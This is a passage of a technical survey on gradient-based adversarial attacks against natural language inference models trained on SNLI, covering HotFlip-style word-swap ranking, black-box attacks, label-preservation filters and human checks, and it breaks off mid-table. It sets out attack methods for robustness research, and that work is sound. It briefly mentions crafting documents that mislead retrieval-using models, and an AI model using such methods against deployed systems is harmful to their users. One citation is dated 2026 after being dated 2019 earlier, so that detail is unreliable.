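# Gradient-based adversarial examples for natural language inference models trained on SNLI

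## SNLI, the models trained on it, and what counts as an adversarial pair

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and takes the premise as true. It returns "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if neither is the case. Since 2015, researchers have trained neural networks for this task on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), and several of these networks label close to nine in ten unseen pairs correctly. But changing a word or two can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Anyone who has the network's weights can search for such changes systematically, because the gradient of the network's error with respect to its input estimates which changes will increase the error most. The edited pairs found this way are gradient-based adversarial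 examples. Researchers use them to measure how fragile a model is, to find out what it relies on, and to provide extra training data.

### The corpus

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI and includes these example pairs. The letters in the last column are five annotators' votes.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Votes |
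|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment | E E E E E |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral | N N E N N |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction | C C C C C |

The third pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene, since a race car can start in front of a crowd while a man somewhere else drives down a lonely road. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat, and neutral if there may have been two. They addressed this ambiguity by tying both sentences to a single photograph. The correct label of an SNLI pair is therefore the one a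 reader would give assuming a shared scene, and the same holds for a pair that an attacker has edited.

The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk read the captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption they wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. The procedure also introduced annotation artifacts, which are patterns of wording in the hypotheses that can reveal the label without the premise.

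For about a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators each chose a label. With the writer's own label this made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. The gold label differed from the writer's on 6.8%, and no label won three votes on 2.0%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. All development and test pairs went through this check, but most training pairs did not, so their gold label is the one the worker was asked to write for. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) dropped the pairs without a majority in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, which left 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for development and 9,824 for testing.

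MultiNLI, a related corpus, was built by a similar procedure but takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English (*Lost in Inference*, 2024). Accuracies on SNLI and MultiNLI are not interchangeable.

### The models

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, give a form that fits all the models discussed here. Each word becomes an embedding, a vector of numbers. A scoring function takes the embeddings of both sentences and returns three scores $s_1, s_2, s_3$, one per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

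$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability. Models differ in their scoring functions and, to a lesser degree, their embeddings.

The decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues is the simplest of those that researchers commonly attack. It looks up each word's 300-dimensional vector in GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and projects it down to 200 dimensions. It then softly aligns the two sentences by computing, for each word in one, a weighted average of the words in the other, with the largest weights on the words that match best. A small network compares each word with its aligned average, and the model adds up the results and passes the sums to a final classifier. The basic version ignores word order and reached 86.3% accuracy on the SNLI test set. An extension that uses some information about word distance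 reached 86.8%. Both versions classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as entailed by a premise in which the horses pull the carriage and the dog sits in it.

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) presented ESIM in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*. It also starts from GloVe vectors and aligns the two sentences, but it takes word order into account. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs through the sentence once from each end, first gives every word a vector that depends on its neighbours. After the alignment, the model adds two features, the difference and the product of each word's vector and its aligned average, which are meant to sharpen relations such as contradiction. A second LSTM processes the result, and the classifier receives the average and the maximum over all positions. ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI. Unlike decomposable attention, it also adjusts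 the word vectors during training.

Fine-tuned transformers make up the third family. They are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on labelled pairs. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It packs premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special token in front and a separator between the sentences. The input vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding, a sentence embedding that marks which sentence the token belongs to, and a position embedding. An attacker who swaps a token changes only the token embedding. In every layer, each token can draw on all the others in both sentences. A single added layer computes the label scores from the special token's final vector.

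ELECTRA has nearly the same architecture as BERT but is pretrained differently. BERT learns to fill in masked tokens. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) had a small generator network replace some tokens with plausible alternatives and trained a second network to detect the replacements, then discarded the generator and fine-tuned the detector. Their smallest version has 14 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base, and has become a convenient model for experiments. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) fine-tuned it on SNLI for three epochs. An ELECTRA model in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reached 88.98% on the validation set, about a point above ESIM's test score.

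### Loss and input gradient

All these models train by minimising cross-entropy loss. For a single pair $x$ with gold label $y$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the model gives the gold label a probability of 95%, and about 3.0 when the probability is 5%. With three labels, the model's answer must be right if the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the gold label then has more than half the probability, and must be wrong if the loss is above $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. An attacker who wants an error can therefore try to increase the loss, which varies smoothly even where the model's answer does not change.

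Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, averages it over a batch of pairs and moves the weights a small step downhill. The sentences stay as they are. For the input gradient the weights stay as they are, and the derivative is taken with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$. The same backward pass through the network, backpropagation, delivers both. By the chain rule,

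$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{k} \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\right)\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial e_i}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ equals one for the gold label and zero for the others. The result is one vector per token, as long as the embedding: 300 numbers for a GloVe vector in ESIM, 128 in the small ELECTRA. Moving $e_i$ a very short way along this vector raises the loss faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. The formula also shows a practical nuisance. When the model is nearly certain of the gold label, every factor in brackets is close to zero and the whole gradient shrinks.

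In ESIM and the transformers, the embeddings are weights, so the gradients used for training and for attacks overlap. Training sums the derivatives from every occurrence of a word and updates that word's vector for all sentences. An attack uses the derivative at one position in one sentence pair and replaces the word there without changing any vectors.

### From pixels to words

Researchers used input gradients to attack classifiers of other data before they attacked language models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) followed the gradient of a classifier's score to get malicious PDF files past a detector. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that a network misclassifies after a barely visible change, and found that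 many of them also fooled separately trained networks. Its method needed a slow optimisation for each image, whereas *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) needed only a single gradient computation. The first gradient attack on text, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), targeted a classifier of film reviews. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one gradient to rank all possible swaps of a character or word, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of that ranking to decomposable attention and ESIM models trained on SNLI.

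Moving from images to text is harder than this list makes it look. Goodfellow and colleagues shift every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this changes the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for an image with many thousands of pixels even though $\epsilon$ is small.

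Words cannot be changed this way. Adding $\epsilon$ to an embedding produces a vector that belongs to no word, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to switch to another word's vector, which is usually far away, while the gradient describes the loss only near the current vector. A prediction made from the gradient can therefore be wrong, and the only way to check it is to run the model on the edited pair.

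The other obstacle is that editing text can change its meaning. A change too small for an 8-bit image file to record cannot alter what the image shows, but replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review alters the review, and Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the model should then change its answer. This problem is especially acute for SNLI because its hypotheses average only 8.3 tokens. Counting the changed words is not enough to tell whether the meaning has been preserved. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that two edits that change the same number of words may produce a near-synonym in one case and an opposite in the other.

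The film-review attack shows both obstacles. Papernot and colleagues replaced a chosen word with the dictionary word whose embedding lay most nearly in the direction the gradient indicated, and repeated this until the prediction flipped. The attack worked on all 2,000 training reviews, changing on average about 9 words out of 71. One review, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the classifier got wrong. The edited sentence is ungrammatical, but a human reader would still take it for a complaint. The classifier was also weak, with 100% accuracy on its training reviews but 78% on new ones.

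### Adversarial pairs and how to count them

An adversarial pair is an edited premise-hypothesis pair whose correct label is known and which the model labels wrongly, having labelled the original pair correctly. If an attacker replaces "men" with "guys" in the soccer pair from the table, the correct label is still entailment, so the attack succeeds if the model now answers "neutral". If the attacker instead replaces "Some" with "No", the correct label becomes contradiction, and the attack fails if the model changes its answer to "contradiction". If the model still answers "entailment", it is wrong, and the pair is adversarial even though the prediction did not change. Most attacks use edits like the first, which are meant to preserve the correct label.

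An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute input gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs, either the three probabilities or the bare label. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly, or can train a substitute, attack that with gradients and hope the adversarial examples transfer to the target. Biggio and colleagues had already tested the substitute method, and Wallace and colleagues used it in their SNLI experiment, computing gradients on two models and keeping a third, with different embeddings, as the black box. White-box access is the natural assumption for people testing their own model, since they have the weights and the test is more severe.

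Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack wants a particular one, say contradiction for pairs whose gold label is entailment. (*Wild Patterns* (2017) uses the terms error-generic and error-specific.) *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the one-step image attack both ways, and the difference is a sign and a label:

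$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right) \qquad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\right) \qquad \text{(targeted at label } t\text{)}$$

The untargeted attack increases the loss on the gold label $y$, while the targeted attack decreases the loss on the desired label $t$. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with SNLI's three they can lead to different word choices.

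Papers commonly report two measures of an attack's outcome. The attack success rate $S$ is the share of originally correct pairs that the attack turns into errors; for a targeted attack, only errors with the desired label count. Accuracy under attack $A'$ is the share of all pairs that the model labels correctly after the attack. If $A$ is the accuracy before the attack and the attacker leaves alone the pairs that the model already gets wrong, then $A' = A(1 - S)$. For example, an attack with a 50% success rate lowers a model's accuracy from 88% to 44%. The equation holds only roughly when the attacker adds the same word to every pair, because the word may also correct some of the model's errors.

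Accuracy under attack should be reported with the original accuracy, preferably for each label on SNLI. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the original accuracy was 91.0% on entailment pairs, 88.1% on neutral pairs and 79.5% on contradiction pairs, so a final accuracy of 70% would be a loss of 21 points on entailment but less than 10 on contradiction. A success rate means little without the number of changes the attacker could make and how confident the model must be in its wrong answer for the attack to count as a success. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier by changing up to 10% of the characters in each text, and succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when they counted only errors to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9.

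## Choosing which words may change and keeping the true label

Before computing any gradient, the attacker has to decide which sentence of the pair to edit, how many edits to allow, and whether to replace, insert or delete words. These choices affect how often the model's answer changes and how often the correct label changes with it, in which case the model has made no error. Most of the published evidence comes from black-box attacks, but it is relevant to gradient attacks too, because they choose among the same kinds of edits and differ mainly in how they rank them.

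### Which side, how many words, which operation

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) edited the premises and hypotheses of SNLI pairs separately. Their attack masks one word at a time to find the words the target model relies on most, then takes replacements from a second BERT that predicts plausible words for each position. They compared it with TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which looks up replacements in a table of word vectors. The target was a fine-tuned BERT with 89.4% accuracy before the attack.

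| Attack | Edited side | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per pair | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | hypothesis | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 | 0.40 |
| BERT-Attack | premise | 16.1% | 9.3% | 30 | 0.55 |
| TextFooler | hypothesis | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 0.45 |
| TextFooler | premise | 20.8% | 33.4% | 142 | 0.54 |

The last column compares the original and edited sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. Identical sentences score 1.

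Both attacks cause more errors when they edit the hypothesis, most likely because hypotheses are shorter, averaging 8 words against 18 for premises. A hypothesis makes one short claim, so almost every content word matters, whereas the premise is a caption with details that the hypothesis doesn't mention. Annotation artifacts in the hypothesis probably widen the gap, since the model can still use them when only the premise is edited. Some of the extra "errors" may also be pairs whose correct label has changed, because edited hypotheses have lower similarity scores with their originals than edited premises do. Li and colleagues favoured attacking premises because a very short sentence gives BERT little context for choosing a sensible replacement.

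Percentage limits on word changes are also awkward for short sentences. A 10% limit allows four changes in a 43-word news item but none in an eight-word hypothesis. BERT-Attack changes 12.4% of the words in hypotheses, or about one word per hypothesis, and 9.3% of the words in premises, or between one and two words per premise. A limit stated as a number of words is clearer for SNLI.

Gradient attacks mostly replace words, because the input gradient covers only positions already in the sentence and an insertion creates a new one. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) allows replacement, insertion and deletion in the black-box version of its attack but only replacement in the white-box version. An attacker can insert a placeholder word and then use the gradient to replace it, but that gradient is computed for the sentence with the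 placeholder, not the original. Universal trigger attacks use this method, though keeping the true label after adding a word is a separate problem.

### Why a near-synonym can change the label

An edit to a natural language inference example has to preserve the logical relation between two sentences, which is easier to break than the writer's opinion in sentiment analysis. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis turns entailment into neutral, because the kid may be a boy. The same swap in a film review would rarely affect whether the review is favourable. Making the swap in both the premise and the hypothesis would keep the entailment, which is one argument for letting an attack edit them together.

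The general pattern follows from the definitions of the labels. Call one sentence narrower than another if it entails the other but not the reverse, as "a girl is running" is narrower than "a kid is running". Apart from rewordings with exactly the same meaning, only these edits are certain to keep the label:

| Gold label | Safe change to the hypothesis | Safe change to the premise |
|---|---|---|
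| entailment | make it broader | make it narrower |
| contradiction | make it narrower | make it narrower |
| neutral | none | make it broader |

Neutral hypotheses lose their true label most easily when edited. One SNLI premise describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis that two men are smiling and laughing at cats is neutral. Shortened to "Two men are smiling", the hypothesis follows from the premise. Changed to say that two old men are laughing at the cats, it contradicts the premise.

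An attack can change the true label along with the model's prediction, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The premise is "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth", and the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth" follows from it. The white-box version of their attack, a sampling method that favours fluent sentences, changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his home". The model switched from "entailment" to "neutral", which counted as a success for the attack even though "neutral" is the correct label for the new hypothesis.

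Changing "male" to "man" keeps the correct label, since the premise mentions a man. Changing "mouth" to "home" makes the correct label neutral, because the premise doesn't indicate where the man lives. He might be singing in his kitchen or on a stage abroad. The model's prediction of neutral is therefore right, and the pair is not adversarial. The prediction looks like an error only if the attacker still compares it with the old gold label.

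A rival attack changed the same hypothesis to "a masculine has a device near his mouth". The English is bad, but a reader who works out the meaning would still call it an entailment. This edit was therefore valid, unlike the more fluent one, and the model's answer of "neutral" was an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not require replacements to have similar meanings. Their volunteers checked labels only for film reviews, where at least 96.7% of the examples passed. For SNLI, the volunteers ranked fluency.

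Other studies did compare the two tasks, and the results were worse for inference. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and attacked sentences, the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of SNLI pairs, with 100 examples of each. Li and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators, whose accuracy fell after the attack from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI drop to edits of words that the premise and hypothesis originally shared.

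### What the usual filters miss

Attacks rarely check the true label directly. They pass candidate edits through automatic filters, on the assumption that any edit that passes keeps roughly the original meaning. TextFooler starts with up to 50 neighbours of a word whose vectors have a cosine similarity to that word's vector above 0.7. It keeps those with the same part of speech and rejects any that make the whole sentence too dissimilar to the original. Other attacks add a language model or a grammar checker.

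**Embedding similarity.** TextFooler uses word vectors that have been counter-fitted, which means synonyms are pulled together and antonyms pushed apart. This helps with opposites but does not address the difference between "kid" and "girl". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked candidate replacements for words in news articles against WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by word sense. A word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense and no antonyms. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer right-sense synonyms and an occasional antonym. Li and colleagues describe removing antonyms only for sentiment tasks, although changing "outside" to "inside" can turn an entailment into a contradiction. WordNet synonymy is a strict standard, since a broader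 word that fails it may still be harmless in an entailed hypothesis.

**The part-of-speech filter** is meant to preserve grammar, but it allows "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows", because both words are verbs. The filter also depends on the tagger. Jin and colleagues report "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where "motorcycle" replaced "biking", which can be a noun or a verb.

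A fluency check uses a language model to score how probable the hypothesis is. It may reject "a masculine has a device", but it gives no grounds for rejecting "near his home", because that phrase is ordinary English and the score doesn't depend on the premise.

Chiang and Lee found that swapping in antonyms lowered the sentence similarity score about as much as swapping in synonyms. Even with random common words, the average score stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold at around 0.85 or lower. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity filter from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack fell only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI, compared with a fall from 11.5% to 6.2% on film reviews. They observe that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 tokens, the length of most SNLI sentences.

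**Grammar checking.** Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors.

Stricter settings change the results considerably. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether edits preserved the meaning of sentiment texts and raised TextFooler's thresholds until the average answer was about "agree". This required a similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. They also added LanguageTool. On SNLI, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. They then removed one filter at a time:

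| Filters in use | Success rate on SNLI |
|---|---|
| all three, strict | 7.2% |
| without grammar checking | 9.0% |
| without sentence similarity | 31.2% |
| without word similarity | 69.8% |

Neither the original 94.5% nor the 7.2% measures how often BERT fails on pairs with an unchanged label. Morris and colleagues set the thresholds using sentiment data and collected no human ratings for SNLI. A strict threshold can reject valid edits, such as replacing a word in an entailed hypothesis with a much broader one, and can still allow a near-synonym that changes the label.

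### Asking people

Human relabelling is the only one of these checks that tests whether the label is still correct, provided that people read both sentences and choose among all three labels. Many studies measure something else. Morris and colleagues had judges rate whether edits preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Judges also told TextFooler's edited film reviews from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the stricter version of TextFooler, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

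*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which 378 people judged texts from nine word-swap attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants chose the dataset's label for 71.9% of the attacked texts and 88.8% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 points of disagreement. They chose the dataset's label for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, close to the rate for the originals, and for 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. For BAE and CLARE, two other attacks that take replacements from a language model, the rate was 55.4% each, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. Participants identified 60.3% of the attacked texts as computer-altered.

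None of the nine attacks uses input gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip, the main gradient-based candidate, because the available implementation did not work with recent BERT-based models. Gradient attacks may well do worse, since the gradient is used to find changes that damage the model's predictions, regardless of meaning, but this survey cannot show whether they do.

People find valid word swaps difficult too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words by hand and fooled the classifier about half the time. Their examples were about as natural and grammatical as those from automatic attacks under similar constraints. Some of the awkwardness therefore seems to come from the restriction to single-word swaps, and better software would not remove it.

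### Looking for answers that cannot all be right

Minervini and Riedel avoid the need for a gold label by testing the model's answers against one another. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A model that answers "contradiction" in one order and something else in the other has made a mistake, whatever the correct labels are. They turn the size of the conflict into an inconsistency loss, which for this rule is

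$$J(A,B)=\max\bigl(0,\;p_\theta(\text{contradiction}\mid A,B)-p_\theta(\text{contradiction}\mid B,A)\bigr)$$

where the first sentence in the brackets is the premise. The loss is close to 1 when the model is sure of a contradiction in one order and sure that there is none in the other. Even without any editing, models violated such rules often. These are the violation rates on sentences from SNLI's training set, as a share of the cases to which each rule applied:

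| Rule | Decomposable attention | ESIM |
|---|---|---|
| A entails A | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| If A contradicts B, B contradicts A | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| If A entails B, B does not contradict A | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| If B is neutral given A, B does not contradict A | 16.32% | 10.08% |

A fifth rule says that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

To find worse violations, Minervini and Riedel edit sentences by changing a word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence. They look for edits that increase the inconsistency loss and use a language model to exclude implausible sentences. In one case, they started from "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". Changing the second "pushing" to "carrying" raised the loss from 0.01 to 0.92.

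This search does not use input gradients. The method uses gradients only afterwards, to update the model's weights so that it violates the rules less. A gradient-based version is possible because the inconsistency loss depends smoothly on the embeddings wherever it is above zero, so an attacker could rank word swaps by their estimated effect on it.

An inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong. In another of Minervini and Riedel's examples, decomposable attention predicted that a sentence about a boy drinking from a fountain entails "A male is getting a drink of water", and that this entails "A man is getting a drink of water", but not that the first sentence entails the third. The second prediction is wrong because a male need not be a man, but a person has to recognise that. To build a test set with known labels, Minervini and Riedel selected the SNLI test pairs with the highest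 inconsistency, added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. On the set built from decomposable attention's 100 most inconsistent pairs, that model scored 47.4% and ESIM scored 72.4%.

### Deriving the new label from the edit

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) starts from the gold label and restricts its edits so that the new label follows logically. It uses natural logic, a system for reasoning directly on the words of a sentence. The effect of a broader word depends on context. Replacing "girl" with "kid" makes "A girl is running" broader but "No girl is running" narrower, so the attack uses a parser to work out the direction at each position. It then draws synonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and opposites from WordNet, and can also add or remove negations, adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases. A language model ranks the candidates by fluency,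 and the attack keeps at most the top 100. It edits only hypotheses and tries up to 500 versions of each.

To keep the label, the attack broadens entailed hypotheses and narrows contradictory and neutral ones. It uses three kinds of edit to flip the label. The SNLI success rates below count an edited pair only if the model got it wrong and a majority of at least three crowdworkers confirmed the intended label.

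| Intended change of label | Edited hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | broader or narrower, as above | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| entailment to contradiction | incompatible with the original | 37.9% | 43.5% |
| entailment to neutral | narrower than the original | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| contradiction to entailment | follows from the original's negation | 33.4% | 36.4% |

Only some of these edits are logically guaranteed to produce the intended label. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it also entails anything broader and contradicts anything incompatible with the hypothesis. The rules that start from a contradiction are also sound, but the two that aim for a neutral label are not. Narrowing a neutral hypothesis can produce a contradiction, as with the two old men. Narrowing an entailed hypothesis can leave it entailed. For example, if the premise says a girl is running, it entails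 both "a kid is running" and "a girl is running." Zheng and Zhu also point out that their rules for adding and removing phrases do not guarantee the label. They exclude flips from contradiction to neutral, and any flip that starts from neutral, as too unreliable. The results therefore depend on the crowdworkers' check.

Under the same label check, TextFooler succeeded on 34.5% of SNLI pairs against BERT, and BERT-Attack on 31.6%. In the earlier table, which did not apply this check, TextFooler cut accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, a success rate of about 95%. Invalid labels may not explain the whole gap, because the set-ups also differ. For example, the attacks in this comparison could edit both sentences. NatLogAttack's advantage in keeping labels is small, at 1.2 points over TextFooler on BERT and 1.0 over the next-best attack on RoBERTa.

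Attacks that flipped the true label needed 1.0 to 2.9 queries per success on average, compared with 43 to 45 for attacks that kept it the same. In one example, the premise has a little boy riding a yellow bicycle, and the original hypothesis is that his bike is blue. The attack put "It is false that" in front of the hypothesis, which made it true, and RoBERTa still answered "contradiction". Gradient attacks usually try to change the model's answer, but when the true label flips, the answer has to stay the same, so the attack should no longer look for a large predicted change in the loss on the old label.

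## Ranking word replacements by the gradient

An attacker who may change only one word of an eight-token hypothesis, with a vocabulary of 30,000, has about 240,000 possible replacements. Finding the most damaging one by trial means running the model on each. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) avoids nearly all of these runs by using a single gradient computation to score the replacements, and most later gradient attacks on text use some version of this score.

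### The score

Suppose that word $a$ stands at some position in the pair, and the attacker considers putting word $b$ there. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be their embeddings and $g$ the input gradient at that position. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus the slope times the distance moved. For the loss, with everything else in the pair unchanged, this gives

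$$L(e_b) \approx L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top g$$

The second term is the HotFlip score, the first-order estimate of how much the swap changes the loss. It is large when $b$ lies far from $a$ in a direction that increases the loss. At a given position, $e_a^\top g$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $e_b^\top g$. Comparing swaps at different positions requires the full difference, $e_b^\top g - e_a^\top g$.

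Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the score using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for a word $w$ is $e_w^\top g$. Their formula subtracts the derivative for $a$ from the derivative for $b$, so it gives the same number as the embedding form, which Wallace and colleagues used. The embedding form also works for BERT, since a swap changes only the token embedding.

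A targeted attack uses the loss on the desired label and picks the replacement with the lowest score. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for examining language models, includes both targeted and untargeted versions.

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass gives $g$ for every position. If the rows of a matrix $G$ are these gradients and the rows of $E$ are the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, then the product $GE^\top$ contains $e_w^\top g$ for every word at every position. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) scores all candidates with this single matrix product. For an eight-token hypothesis and the small ELECTRA's 128-number embeddings, the product takes about 31 million multiplications. Wallace and colleagues report that scoring the vocabulary took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered.

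Recent papers still use the score. *CamoDocs* (2026) rederives it to choose tokens for documents that mislead language models that can access a document collection. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the score to alter a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the embeddings have two dimensions instead of hundreds. The premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis is "A man is performing", and the gold label is entailment. The loss is 0.2, so the model gives entailment a probability of about 82%. The embedding of "performing" is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the gradient at its position is $(2, -1)$, so the loss rises if the embedding's first number increases or its second decreases.

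| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "performing" | Score | Predicted loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| playing | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| entertaining | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.3) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| sleeping | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.0, −1.0) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.45 |

For "entertaining", the score is $0.4 \times 2 + (-0.3) \times (-1) = 1.1$.

"Sleeping" has by far the highest score but is useless to the attacker. A man playing a guitar on stage is not asleep, so the correct label becomes contradiction, and a model that predicts contradiction has made no error. Such words can be expected to score high because the score estimates the loss on the old gold label, and a good model's loss on that label should rise steeply when an edit makes the label false. A cosine threshold of 0.8 removes "sleeping" here, though similarity filters still let through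 some words that change the label.

The next candidate, "entertaining", has a predicted loss of 1.3, which is above 1.10, so the model should misclassify the pair. Suppose the attacker runs the model on the edited pair and finds a loss of 0.9, with probabilities of 0.41 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0.09 for contradiction. The model predicts "neutral", so the attack succeeds as long as human readers still call the pair an entailment.

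The run was necessary because a loss of 0.9 is in the range where the loss alone does not determine the model's answer. If the other two labels had received probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29, the loss would have been the same, but the model would still have answered "entailment".

### Why the estimate fails for distant words

The prediction for "entertaining" was 0.4 too high because the gradient gives the slope at "performing", and the slope changes on the way to the new word. The next term of the Taylor expansion describes this change:

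$$L(e_b) = L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_b - e_a)^\top H\,(e_b - e_a) + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient varies. If the attacker moves twice as far in the same direction, the first-order term doubles but the second-order term quadruples. In the example, "playing" is 0.14 away from "performing", "entertaining" 0.5 and "sleeping" 1.41. If the whole error came from the second-order term and the curvature were the same in all three directions, the error would be 0.03 for "playing" and 3.2 for "sleeping", which is more than the predicted rise.

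Part of the curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm. If the label scores were linear in the embedding, the loss would curve upwards, and the real rise would be at least as large as the estimate. In the example it is smaller, so the layers of the network must curve the loss downwards. An attacker cannot know in advance which effect will be stronger.

*Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses gradient estimates to choose examples for a language model's prompt, and its results give an idea of how far an input embedding can move while such estimates stay accurate. The error was below 1% for movements of up to 10% of the embedding's size with one model, and up to 30% with another, Qwen-7B-Instruct. Word swaps usually move the embedding further. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 63% of that length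 apart, and keeping the distance to 10% would require a similarity of 0.995.

Li and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes for an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They were looking for swaps that lower the loss, because a text with almost no loss teaches a model almost nothing. The predicted direction was generally right, but the size was not:

| State of the LSTM | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
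|---|---|---|
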